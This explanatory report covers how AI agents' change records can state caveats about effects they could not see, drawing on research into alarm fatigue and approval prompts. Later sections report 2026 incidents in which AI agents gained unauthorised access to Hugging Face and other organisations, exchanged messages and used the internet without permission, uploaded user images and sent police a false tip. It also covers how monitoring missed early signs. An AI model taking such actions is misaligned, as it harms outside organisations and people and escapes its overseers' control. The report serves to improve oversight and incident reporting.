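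"The agent cannot see whether the recipients forwarded the email. Anyone who received a copy could be working to the new dates. The recipients can tell you who they forwarded it to."

This version states the limit first, so "could" in the next sentence describes a consequence of forwarding and doesn't suggest that forwarding happened. It also gives the manager a step to take before moving the dates back.

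If the agent did search, the caveat could read: "The agent searched the company's mail log at 10:18 and found no forwarded copies. The log does not cover personal accounts."

### Probabilities in a caveat

A number would remove the vagueness of "may", but it could look more reliable than it is. Slovic and colleagues describe experiments in which people gave a range that they were supposed to be 98% sure contained the true value of an unknown quantity. The true value fell outside the range 20% to 50% of the time, rather than the expected 2%.

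Experts also made this mistake. Seven internationally known engineers estimated how high an embankment could be built before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of including the right answer, and none of the seven ranges did.

In another experiment, people chose the more common of two causes of death and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right only 73% of the time. A second group, which heard a 20-minute lecture on probability and odds, did somewhat better but was still overconfident.

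These results are about people, so they don't show how well an AI model estimates the chance that an email will be passed on. But they are another reason to state the basis for any probability in a record.

How a question is framed can also greatly change people's estimates. Slovic and colleagues report a study in which four groups estimated how deadly various conditions were. One group estimated how many of every 100,000 people who had a heart attack would die, and its typical answer was 13,011. Another group estimated the same thing in a different form, as the number of people who survived for each one who died, and its answers implied only 131 deaths per 100,000.

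That study measured the estimates people produce, not how they interpret numbers in a report. Even so, it would be sensible to give every probability in a record in the same form. If one caveat uses "4 in 20 forwarded it" and another uses "9 in 10 did not act on it", the manager has to convert one before comparing them.

### Wording rules and the evidence for them

None of these experiments used change records, so "tested" in the table means that researchers tested the idea on car faults or headlines.

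| Rule | Example | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Name important kinds of effect before using a catch-all. | "The agent could not check programs that bill by due date." | Tested: people gave too little weight to causes that a list didn't name. |
| Mark what the agent checked as well as what it didn't. | "Read back: tasks 1 to 10. Not read back: tasks 11 and 12." | Tested: marking true headlines removed the implied truth effect. |
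| Don't rely only on a general explanation of what silence means. | Add a specific caveat about billing to the coverage statement. | Tested: both effects occurred after people had read such explanations. |
| State the limit before the possible effect. | "The agent cannot see forwarding. A supplier could have the new dates." | Inferred from what each sentence implies |
| Write "found no" only after a search, and describe the search. | "The agent searched the mail log at 10:18." | Inferred from how much a search should change the reader's estimate |
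| Give the basis of any probability. | "Recipients forwarded 4 of the last 20 schedules." | Inferred from studies of overconfidence |

Researchers could test the inferred rules with little effort. They could give managers the same schedule change with different caveats and ask each to decide whether to move the dates back. In half the cases, the billing program would have issued invoices, and in the other half it would never have received the dates. The most useful wording would lead managers to ask about billing when the record gave them reason to, without making them investigate every change. Asking managers only whether they trusted the record would not identify that wording, because they might trust "No forwarding was found" most even if it kept them from asking about billing when they should.

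## Choosing caveats so that readers keep reading them

Even a well-worded caveat won't help a manager who has stopped reading caveats. Alarm fatigue has at least two possible causes. One is habituation, where people respond less to a warning because they have seen it or similar ones many times. The other is learning from experience that the warnings seldom matter. Changing how caveats look might help a manager who is used to them, but a manager who has found them irrelevant needs better-chosen ones.

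### Habituation to security warnings

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments on habituation. In the first, 15 people lay in a brain scanner and looked at pictures of security warnings, seeing each one four times a day for five consecutive days. With repetition, their eyes rested on fewer points in each picture, and activity fell in parts of the brain that process images. Attention partly recovered overnight but still declined over the five days.

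The second experiment followed 102 students for 15 weekdays. Each day they chose three apps from an online store, installed them on their own phones and ranked them. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students not to install any app that requested one of four permissions, such as charging their credit card or deleting their photos. For 55 students, the permission warning always looked the same. For the other 47, its appearance kept changing, sometimes with animation.

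Both groups initially rejected 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, the students with the unchanging warning rejected 55%, and those with the changing one rejected 76%. The students saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, so habituation can occur even when warnings are infrequent.

Irrelevance probably doesn't explain the decline, because more than a third of the warnings listed a forbidden permission. The students might have learned that nothing bad happened when they ignored a warning, but that doesn't easily explain why the changing warnings worked better, because both groups could have learned it.

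Habituation can also spread from one kind of message to another. *The Fog of Warnings* describes three experiments on how people used to routine notifications also respond less to security warnings, possibly even when they can consciously tell the two apart. Giving the warnings a different look or a different way to respond reduced the problem. A manager who gets dozens of tracker notifications a day might therefore skim a caveat in the same format even the first time it appears.

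### Irrelevant and repeated clinical alerts

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. Their software showed them about 1.27 million reminders, such as prompts to offer a vaccine, and about 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. A typical clinician accepted 19% of their reminders. As a group, the clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts.

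After adjustment for other differences, clinicians' acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder they received per visit. For example, if a clinician accepted 20% of reminders, one more per visit would correspond to a rate of 14%, and two more to about 10%. Acceptance was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. The number of patients a clinician saw made no clear difference.

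Ancker and colleagues used repeated alerts as a sign of low relevance, though the effect of repeats might look like habituation. They had more than a million alerts, too many to review by hand, and earlier research had found that repeated alerts are often uninformative. To test for habituation separately, they tracked six new reminders. If clinicians were getting used to a reminder, its acceptance rate should have started high and then fallen. Only the flu vaccination reminder showed this pattern, and later in the season more patients had probably had the vaccine elsewhere.

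Six reminders are too few to rule out habituation. These clinicians also typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year, so they may already have been used to reminders in general. Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Both causes probably contribute to alarm fatigue. Their study was also observational, and clinicians may have been right to reject many of the alerts.

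A lack of complaints isn't good evidence that people are reading the caveats. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, one participant reported no fatigue because the hospital's alerts were so poor that staff didn't rely on them. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of research on patient monitors, describes hospitals where staff deliberately disabled or avoided alarms.

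### How often people approve agents' requests

Coding agents often ask for permission before they run a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* attributes an earlier figure of 93% for prompts to Anthropic. Most of the commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people have stopped reading the prompts.

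In a study with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command partway through each coding session. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with fatigue, but even early in a session, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. They may have brought the habit of approving from earlier work, or cared less because the code wasn't their own. Anthropic published the results to support a change to its product, which now replaces most prompts with the automated check.

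Some approval prompts also give people little information to judge by. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about how agents handle files. Weak review by users contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt hadn't told them enough (some reports involved both). A prompt might show the command `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, without showing which files the script will change. A change record has the same fault if it lists tool calls instead of effects.

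Careful people also approve requests too easily. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67%, which isn't a statistically clear difference.

Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more actions. A general warning that records can be incomplete may therefore do little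 to change how managers read them. Only 20% of the developers logged or audited agents' actions, so many change records may have no regular reader.

#### Why reading a record is different

A permission prompt stops the agent until somebody answers, so approving it is the quickest way to continue. A manager can ignore a change record without clicking anything, so its caveats might get less attention than prompts do. But a manager who opens the record to find out whether the dates can be changed back has a question in mind and might read more carefully. The consequences also differ, because a careless approval lets an action happen, while a missed caveat leads to a bad decision about an action that has already happened. We therefore can't use the approval figures to estimate what share of caveats readers skip.

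Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied something closer to reading a record. They gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code. People readily noticed faults that made a check fail, but they often missed faults in code that passed the checks and were still highly confident. Like a failed check, a caveat can give the reader a visible reason to look closer, but only if it stands out from the text around it.

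### What a filter gains and hides

Suppose an agent could write 1,000 caveats over a month of schedule changes, and 20 of them matter. A filter keeps 80% of the important caveats and 10% of the rest:

important caveats shown = 20 × 0.8 = 16

other caveats shown = 980 × 0.1 = 98

The manager sees 114 caveats instead of 1,000, and the share that are important rises from 2% to 14%. But the filter hides four important caveats, and it still shows about six unimportant ones for every important one because 98% of the original caveats were unimportant.

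Whether this is an improvement depends on how much more carefully the manager reads the shorter list. Let *a* be the chance that the manager notices any particular caveat in the full list, and *b* the chance in the filtered list. The filter helps if

16 × *b* > 20 × *a*

which means that *b* must be more than 1.25 times *a*. If the manager notices 10% of the caveats in the full list and 50% in the short one, the filter raises the number of important caveats noticed from two to eight. If the manager would have read all 1,000, the filter only does harm.

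Ancker and colleagues mention that attention might depend on relevance through "probability matching", where people respond to a signal about as often as responding is useful. In a pessimistic version, the manager would read a random 2% of a list in which 2% of the caveats matter. The table compares that manager with one who reads everything, and adds a stricter filter that keeps 50% of the important caveats and 1% of the rest.

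| Filter | Caveats shown | Important caveats noticed by a manager who reads everything | Important caveats noticed with probability matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 20 | 0.4 |
| Keeps 80% of important, 10% of the rest | 114 | 16 | 2.2 |
| Keeps 50% of important, 1% of the rest | About 20 | 10 | 5.1 |

The best choice for one manager is the worst for the other. Real managers are probably between the two, since they can partly judge a caveat's importance from its first few words. But a company that knows its managers skim should be willing to use a stricter filter than one whose managers read closely, even though that hides more caveats.

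A filter that learns from the caveats a manager skips may learn from the manager's fatigue. Some hospitals have tried software that suppresses alerts by learning from each doctor's past responses, and *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* notes that this has proved feasible in single-site studies. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that repeated approval of prompts may reflect habit, tiredness or pressure to keep moving, and not a real preference. If the manager skipped the billing caveat thirty times because nothing had gone wrong yet, the filter would hide it when it mattered.

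### A rule for deciding what to show

A simple rule can help a writer decide which caveats to show:

show the caveat if *p* × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the probability that the effect happened, *L* is the loss the reader could avoid by knowing about it, and *c* is the cost of the reader's attention. This is an aid to judgement, not an established standard. The figures below are hypothetical and use *c* = $2 per caveat.

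| Possible effect | Probability | Avoidable loss | Expected saving | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The billing program issued invoices for the new dates. | 5% | $4,000 | $200 | Show |
| A supplier is working to a forwarded schedule. | 10% | $300 | $30 | Show |
| A chat channel announced the new dates. | 60% | $1 | $0.60 | Hide |
| The mail server stored copies of the email. | 99% | $0 | $0 | Hide |

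The rule hides the two most likely effects. The mail server almost certainly stored copies, but knowing that wouldn't help the manager. The rule counts only avoidable loss because a caveat is useful only if the reader can still do something about the effect.

The agent often won't know the probability, and a made-up figure would be misleading. It can instead calculate how low the probability would have to be before the caveat wasn't worth showing:

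*c* / *L* = $2 / $4,000 = 0.05%

The agent should therefore show the billing caveat unless it has good reason to think the chance is below 1 in 2,000. An agent that can't list the tracker's connections has no such reason. The agent doesn't need to put a probability in the record to decide this.

This approach would allow almost any caveat if the agent could attach a large loss to any effect it imagined. One safeguard is to require each caveat to include a specific step that would reduce the loss, such as asking finance to hold the invoices. This would exclude vague warnings about "possible disruption."

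The attention cost is the hardest part to estimate because it includes more than reading time. An additional caveat can also make the reader less likely to act on the others. Suppose the record already shows the billing caveat, which has an expected saving of $200, and the agent is considering adding the supplier caveat, which would save $30. If the supplier caveat makes the manager 2% less likely to act on the billing caveat, it loses $4 in expected savings and is still worth showing. If the drop is 30%, as in the association that Ancker and colleagues found for clinical reminders, it loses $60 and isn't worth showing. The clinical figure may not apply to change records, and it may not be a causal effect even in hospitals. No published study seems to have measured this effect for change records, so a company would have to try different numbers of caveats and see how its managers respond.

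The avoidable loss also depends on what the reader is about to do. A colleague who is about to change the date of task 7 needs the billing caveat, but one who opens the task to add a comment doesn't. In the hospital interviews, a clinician described dismissing an alert that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for a different purpose. The tracker could display the billing caveat when somebody tries to change a date, instead of when they open the task.

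### Grouping caveats and highlighting what is new

Some caveats can be shorter without losing much information. As described earlier, one entry can cover all 12 tasks and every connected program, with a separate entry for the emails. A participant in the hospital interviews similarly wanted a single alert when all the blood tests were back.

A caveat that groups several possible effects can hide the most serious one. "Some connected programs may have received the new dates" is accurate, but it doesn't distinguish a billing program from a chat channel. The grouped caveat should therefore name the most serious possibility first, as in "Programs that bill or order by due date, among others, may have received the new dates."

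Permanent limits don't need a full explanation in every record. If the agent's account can never list webhooks, and thirty records repeat the same paragraph about it, the manager will learn to skip that part of the page. The company can explain the limit once, in a standing note that each record links to. A record needs its own caveat only when the limit could matter for that change. For example, a link is enough for an edit to a task's description, which is unlikely to affect billing, but the record of a due date change should mention the limit because that change could.

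The record can also highlight anything that has changed since last time: "New: the tracker refused to list the project's automation rules. It allowed this on 2 May." This applies the lesson from Vance and colleagues more usefully than changing colours or animations, because the caveat's appearance changes only when there is new information. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected line-by-line displays of code changes were less likely to approve four of the seven kinds of action without close review. That association doesn't show that the displays caused the extra care, but the displays do give people something specific to check.

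Records that highlight new caveats should still show older ones that remain unresolved. If nobody knows whether the tracker feeds a billing program, that caveat should stay visible in the records of later schedule changes until an administrator finds out. The record can then replace the caveat with the answer and the date it was checked.

### Keeping details one step away

A record can show a short summary first and put the supporting detail behind a link. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested this with an agent that browses the web. They first showed 12 people the full record of the agent's steps. One of the agent's tasks was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it, and only three people noticed.

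In a later experiment, another 12 people judged finished tasks using two displays. One showed the full record, and the other added a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the relevant steps.

| Measure | Full record | With linked checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
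| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people spotted errors faster with the checklist, but with no meaningful improvement in accuracy. Worryingly, people who accepted a wrong answer were more confident about it. These results are rough because the study had so few participants.

The green ticks beside completed requirements may have contributed to this confidence. The researchers wrote the checklist from the agent's own account, so any requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met also got a tick. A change record would have the same problem if it showed a tick beside "Recipients informed" when the agent knew only that the mail server had accepted five messages. The record could instead show "Accepted by the mail server: 5 of 5", which is still short and is limited to what the agent saw.

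The checklist also marked requirements for which the agent hadn't found enough information. In an earlier test of three summary designs, one participant preferred a checklist because it showed what the agent had failed to find, while the other designs suggested confidence "when there really wasn't any". A summary should therefore include the most important gaps, because a manager who sees only successes has no reason to open the linked details.

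### Keeping hidden caveats from causing false assurance

Filtering brings back the problem that caveats were supposed to solve. A manager who sees two caveats may assume that they are the only two, and the filter in the earlier example hid four that mattered. The record can reduce this risk with a coverage statement that always appears in the same place, and a count of the caveats it hides:

"This record does not cover programs that receive data from the tracker, or what recipients did with the email. You can open a list of the 6 hidden caveats: 3 about notifications, 2 about stored copies and 1 about reports."

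The coverage statement appears even when the filter hides every caveat, so the manager never sees a record that looks complete by default. The count shows that the visible caveats are a selection. Breaking the count down by subject helps the manager decide whether to open the list, which is hard to do from "6 more" alone. The harness should calculate the count from the full list, so that the agent can't leave out a caveat that makes its work look bad.

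The count includes only gaps the writer knew about. A record with "0 hidden caveats" could still omit the colleague's nightly script, so a zero should always appear beside the coverage statement.

Managers will probably also become habituated to a statement that appears in every record and stop reading it after a few weeks, which is why the billing caveat has to appear separately when the dates change. The statement is still useful to somebody who returns to the record with a question, such as an auditor or a colleague tracing a strange invoice. It also keeps the record accurate for other programs, which don't skip text because it is repeated.

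A company can test whether its managers still notice caveats. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the person overseeing the agent catches them. For change records, practice exercises would be a better place for this test. A false caveat in a real record could send an administrator looking for a program that doesn't exist, and would give the manager another reason to ignore the next caveat.

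### The case against relying on disclosure

Some legal scholars would question the whole approach. Many laws try to protect people by requiring a business or professional to give them information before they make a decision. Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) argue in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* that these laws generally fail. They blame the politics that produce such rules, the incentives of those who have to disclose, and people's limited ability to use what they receive. They add that disclosure often harms the people it is meant to help. Ben-Shahar (2014) goes further in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, writing that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

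Each of these reasons has a parallel in change records. After an incident, a company may require another caveat because that is cheaper than fixing the cause. The agent's developer may prefer a long list because it shifts blame to the manager who didn't read it. Managers may also lack the time and knowledge to act on the list.

Other scholars think the argument goes too far. *Defending Disclosure*, in The Regulatory Review, replies that the argument ignores many situations in which mandatory disclosure seems to work. Bubb's review of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's book on the subject is titled *TMI? Why the Optimal Architecture of Disclosure Remains TBD*, which presents the best design as an open question.

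A change record may also work better than the small print in a contract. The manager may open it with a particular decision in mind and can act on the answer. The record concerns one change, so its caveats can be specific. A program can also read it and warn the manager at the right time. None of this helps if the record has hundreds of irrelevant lines, so the criticism applies most strongly to records that list everything.

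The criticism also suggests asking whether a caveat is the best remedy. Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2015), in *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, urge policymakers to consider which problems need a more substantial response. For the tracker, the company could give the agent permission to list webhooks, so that the agent could report what it finds instead of repeating a caveat. The company could also make the tracker check the billing program for existing invoices before anyone moves a date back. Anthropic followed similar reasoning when it replaced permission prompts with an automated check, although it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

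Some gaps will remain whatever permissions the agent has. For example, it can't see a phone call to a supplier. These gaps need a caveat, and readers are more likely to notice it if the company has fixed the gaps it can and removed the caveats about them.

### The tracker record in three versions

The first version is silent about everything the agent couldn't see:

> The agent moved the due dates of 12 tasks and emailed the new schedule to five people.

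The manager can read it in a few seconds and will probably conclude that the change is easy to undo.

The second version uses the company's list of 20 programs that could be connected to the tracker, and has a line for each program and task:

> The agent moved the due dates of 12 tasks and emailed the new schedule to five people.
>
> 1. The analytics program may have received the new date of task 1. Not checked.
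> 2. The archive may have received the new date of task 1. Not checked.
> 3. The backup program may have received the new date of task 1. Not checked.
>
> (237 more lines)

The billing program appears in line 4 and in every twentieth line after that. Its 12 lines are all accurate, but none mentions invoices or an administrator who could check. A manager who reads all 240 lines still has to work out which ones matter.

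The third version is selective:

> **Changes:** The agent moved the due dates of 12 tasks at 10:15 and read all 12 back. It emailed the new schedule to five people, and the mail server accepted all five messages.
>
> **Before you move the dates back:**
>
> - Programs that bill or order by due date may have issued documents that you would need to cancel separately. The agent's account cannot list connected programs, but a workspace administrator can. The tracker may keep sending updates until at least 17:16.
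> - Anyone who received a forwarded copy of the email could be working to the new dates. The agent cannot see whether the email was forwarded, but you can check with the five recipients.
>
> **Coverage:** This record lists every edit the agent made in the tracker between 10:00 and 10:20, and the tracker's edit history matches it. It does not cover programs that receive or copy tracker data, or anything recipients did with the email.
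>
> **Hidden:** 6 caveats (3 about notifications, 2 about stored copies, 1 about reports). You can open the list to read them.

If the billing program has issued invoices, this version of the caveat gives the manager a good chance of finding out before moving the dates. The administrator can identify the program, and the finance team can hold or cancel the invoices. If the tracker has no connection to billing, the manager will have sent one message and the administrator will have spent a few minutes on it.

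The selective version can still hide a caveat that matters. For example, a hidden caveat might concern a notification to Tom, who follows task 7 and has cancelled a contractor because of the new date. The manager would see it only by opening the list, and may not bother.

None of the three versions includes the colleague's nightly script, because the agent has no information about it. But the selective version includes a sentence saying that it leaves out programs that copy tracker data. If the colleague reads that sentence, or the manager remembers the spreadsheet, one of them can correct the spreadsheet before anyone plans from the wrong dates.

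## Revising and scoring caveats when hidden effects are found

Suppose an administrator lists the tracker's webhooks the morning after the schedule change and finds the billing program among them. The caveat about billing is now out of date, and anyone who relied on it needs to know what the administrator found. The company has also learned that this caveat was worth writing, which can help it judge how well its agents choose caveats.

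### Open, confirmed, ruled out or expired

A caveat should stay open until somebody can give it one of the other three statuses.

| Status | What it requires | Tracker example |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Nothing | "Programs that bill by due date may have issued invoices." |
| Confirmed | Somebody observed the effect. | The finance team finds invoices based on the new dates. |
| Ruled out | A search that could have found the effect covered the whole period and found nothing. | An administrator reads the full list of connections, past and present, and none leads to a billing program. |
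| Expired | The answer can no longer affect anyone's decision. | The project ended last year, and nobody can now change its invoices. |

Marking a caveat "expired" doesn't mean the effect never happened, and a caveat doesn't expire just because the period it covers has ended. The tracker may stop sending updates at 17:16, but an invoice it triggered will still exist on Friday.

"No new evidence" is a poor reason to close a caveat, because it may only mean that nobody looked. As with the search for forwarded emails, the manager should lower the estimate more if somebody was more likely to notice the effect. Suppose the estimate starts at 30%. If a month of ordinary work would reveal only 10% of such effects and nothing turns up, the estimate falls to 28%. If an administrator's search would find 95% of them and nothing turns up, it falls to 2%.

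Organisations can easily miss what an agent has done to them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic had made contact with two of the three, and neither had noticed the access.

An agent's own developer can also take a long time to notice a hidden effect. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while working on example tasks. Anthropic found it 72 days later, on 28 September, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. A rule that closed caveats after 60 days without new findings would have closed one about this tip 12 days too early. A caveat should have a review date and a person responsible for the review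 instead of an automatic closing date.

### Appending a correction

A correction should be a new entry below the original one:

> **Monday, 10:20 (open)** Programs that bill by due date may receive the new dates and issue invoices. The agent's account cannot list connected programs.
>
> **Tuesday, 09:10 (still open)** A workspace administrator listed the webhooks. The billing program received all 12 dates on Monday at 10:16. Nobody has checked for invoices.
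>
> **Tuesday, 11:30 (confirmed)** The finance team found three invoices that the billing program had issued on Monday night from the new dates. The team cancelled two, but a customer had already received the third.

If the company replaced the first entry with the third, the manager would appear to have moved the dates back on Monday afternoon despite knowing about the invoices. The company also needs the original wording to score the caveat. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach similarly accepts changes to public accounts of a security breach, but thinks making them silently would be a failure. A dated correction preserves what an organisation knew, what changed and why.

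The record can show the latest status first and link to the earlier entries, so that readers don't have to work through the history to find the current answer. If somebody later finds a fourth invoice, they can add another entry in the same way.

### Whom to notify

The finance team should get the correction first, because it can still cancel invoices. The manager and anyone else who opened the record should get it too, along with any program or agent that copied the caveat. People who never saw the record and aren't affected don't need a message, which would add to their alarm fatigue.

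A warning can also stop at a team that doesn't realise its importance. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and code, during an internal security evaluation. OpenAI's technical report describes earlier signs of trouble:

- In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages through a shared service and using the internet without permission.
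- On 27 June, an alert led responders to an evaluation in which agents were using the service this way. They advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop.
- On 5 July, OpenAI took the service offline. The leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message exchange or why it mattered.

The agents broke into Hugging Face six days later. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. An open caveat on the shared service might have helped the people handling the second and third alerts connect them to the first, but no one can know whether it would have prevented the breach.

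Some caveats can be settled only by combining information from two organisations. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved, and the two companies strengthened that evidence by comparing their findings. Neither company's records alone had been enough to identify the cause.

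The record should give the date an effect was found and the date it was reported, so that readers can tell a delay in finding it from a delay in reporting it. Anthropic found its first three incidents on 24 July and sent notices on 27 July. It took much longer to find the false tip, and then about another week to tell the police, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. The police announced on 9 October that they had learned of it that week. They said the tip went to spam, but called the two-month delay "unacceptable". Also on 9 October, US officials said they now required AI companies to notify affected parties.

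Sometimes nobody can identify whom to tell. Sözcü's *Kullanıcıların ChatGPT'ye yüklediği fotoğraflar ortalığa saçıldı*, a Turkish newspaper report, describes 53 images from ChatGPT users that OpenAI's agents uploaded to outside hosting sites. OpenAI said it had anonymised the images, so it couldn't match them to accounts and notify the users. Anonymising them was probably right, but a public notice may now be the only way to reach those users.

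OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised actions by its models since the July breach, according to The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета*, which cites Reuters.

### What the 2026 disclosures revised

Hugging Face disclosed the breach before it knew who was responsible. It said that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the attack but that the model was unknown, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Five days later, OpenAI said its models were behind the breach, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 28 July, OpenAI added that an agent had got into accounts on four other services, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says rogue AI agent attack hit other companies* (2026).

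Anthropic also revised its account. It had dated its earliest incidents to April, but on 9 September it disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which SC Media describes in *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*.

| First account | Revision | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 16 July: the model behind the attack is unknown. | OpenAI, 21 July: its own models were responsible. | 5 days |
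| OpenAI, 21 July: its models broke into Hugging Face. | 28 July: an agent also got into accounts on four other services. | 7 days |
| OpenAI, by 23 July: all work with the main model's family has reportedly stopped. | 29 July: staff find and shut down another version. | 6 days |
| Anthropic, 30 July: three incidents, the earliest in April. | 9 September: a fourth incident, from January. | 41 days |

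The first row is the best example of an open caveat. Hugging Face stated exactly what it didn't know, so OpenAI's answer completed the account without contradicting it. The third row is closer to a false "complete". If the first report had been "staff have stopped every version on the list", a reader would have known to ask whether any versions were missing from it.

Publishing early makes revisions more likely, but waiting would leave affected people uninformed. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, acknowledges that a full investigation of an agent's misbehaviour could take weeks or months. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR suggests that narrower initial investigations could establish basic facts sooner. These early accounts should list the open questions and give a date for the next update.

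### "We found no evidence" and the search behind it

Anthropic said in its July disclosure that it had searched 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. That search missed the January incident. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic used an AI agent to search the transcripts, and that it later widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no further cases.

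The second search covered about 3,400 times as many transcripts, which is reassuring if the first missed the incident because it covered too few. But if the searching agent read the right transcript and misjudged it, a larger search could repeat the mistake. A "none found" entry should therefore include a measure of how well the search works, such as how many known incidents it detects.

The result also depends on what counts as a case. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four more kinds of behaviour, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites. At least one example, the false tip, happened before the September announcement. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe, and they differ in kind from the earlier four, so they don't show that the September result was wrong. But a police department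 that read "no further cases" might reasonably have concluded that no Claude model had sent it anything.

The October post is worded more carefully. Its claim of "minimal real-world impact" applies to "the cases we've identified to date in these categories", so it doesn't cover any cases Anthropic hasn't found or other kinds of behaviour.

OpenAI made a different kind of "no evidence" claim after one of its models accessed non-public parts of an Australian government service. It found no evidence that the model had accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials, according to Mint. The list of data types is useful, but the claim as Mint reports it doesn't include which logs OpenAI searched or whether they covered the whole visit. A change record could include both: "The service's access log covers the whole visit. It lists 14 pages, none with patient records." (The numbers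 here are invented.)

An independent investigation also needs a stated scope. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state that, apart from the redactions they note, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. Readers can then judge how much the withheld material matters, which they couldn't do from the redactions alone.

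Accounts differ on the period Wijk and colleagues examined. Redwood's web version of their report lists 26 June to 13 July, while Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. The report's own dates are probably the better guide. Neither period includes May, when OpenAI's agents began exchanging messages, so the lack of a finding about May isn't evidence that nothing important happened then.

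Anthropic has also signed an agreement with METR for an investigation, initially lasting eight weeks, with access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. In its September assessment, Anthropic stated that it left out an incident that the UK AI Security Institute had reported from its own tests. Without that statement, a reader could have assumed that four was the total number of incidents across all testing of Claude.

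### Precision and recall for caveats

After people check for hidden effects, a company can score the original caveats. Suppose an agent issued 10 caveats, later checks found six hidden effects, and four of the caveats each match a different one of those effects.

precision = caveats that match an effect / caveats issued = 4 / 10 = 40%

recall = hidden effects that a caveat matches / hidden effects found = 4 / 6 = 67%

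Precision is the share of caveats that proved right, and recall is the share of known effects that the record had warned about. Both can change as caveats close or new effects are found, so every score needs a date. If three of the 10 caveats are still open and all prove right, precision rises to 7/10 (70%) and recall to 7/9 (78%). If instead somebody finds two more effects that no caveat mentioned, recall falls to 4/8 (50%).

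Recall also looks higher than it is when checks miss effects. On 30 July, Anthropic's search had found all three incidents known at the time, for a recall of 100%. Adding the January incident lowered recall to three of four, or 75%, and finding another missed incident would lower it again.

Low precision isn't necessarily a fault, since caveats about unlikely but serious effects are worth showing even though most will turn out to be wrong. An agent rewarded for precision would learn to leave them out and write about likely, harmless effects instead.

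Recall can also be high when a record mentions only trivial effects. Suppose the six hidden effects include one with an avoidable loss of $4,000, one of $300 and four of $1 each. A record that mentions only the four small ones has a recall of 67%. Weighting recall by avoidable loss would lower that to about 0.1%, because the record covers only $4 of a possible $4,304.

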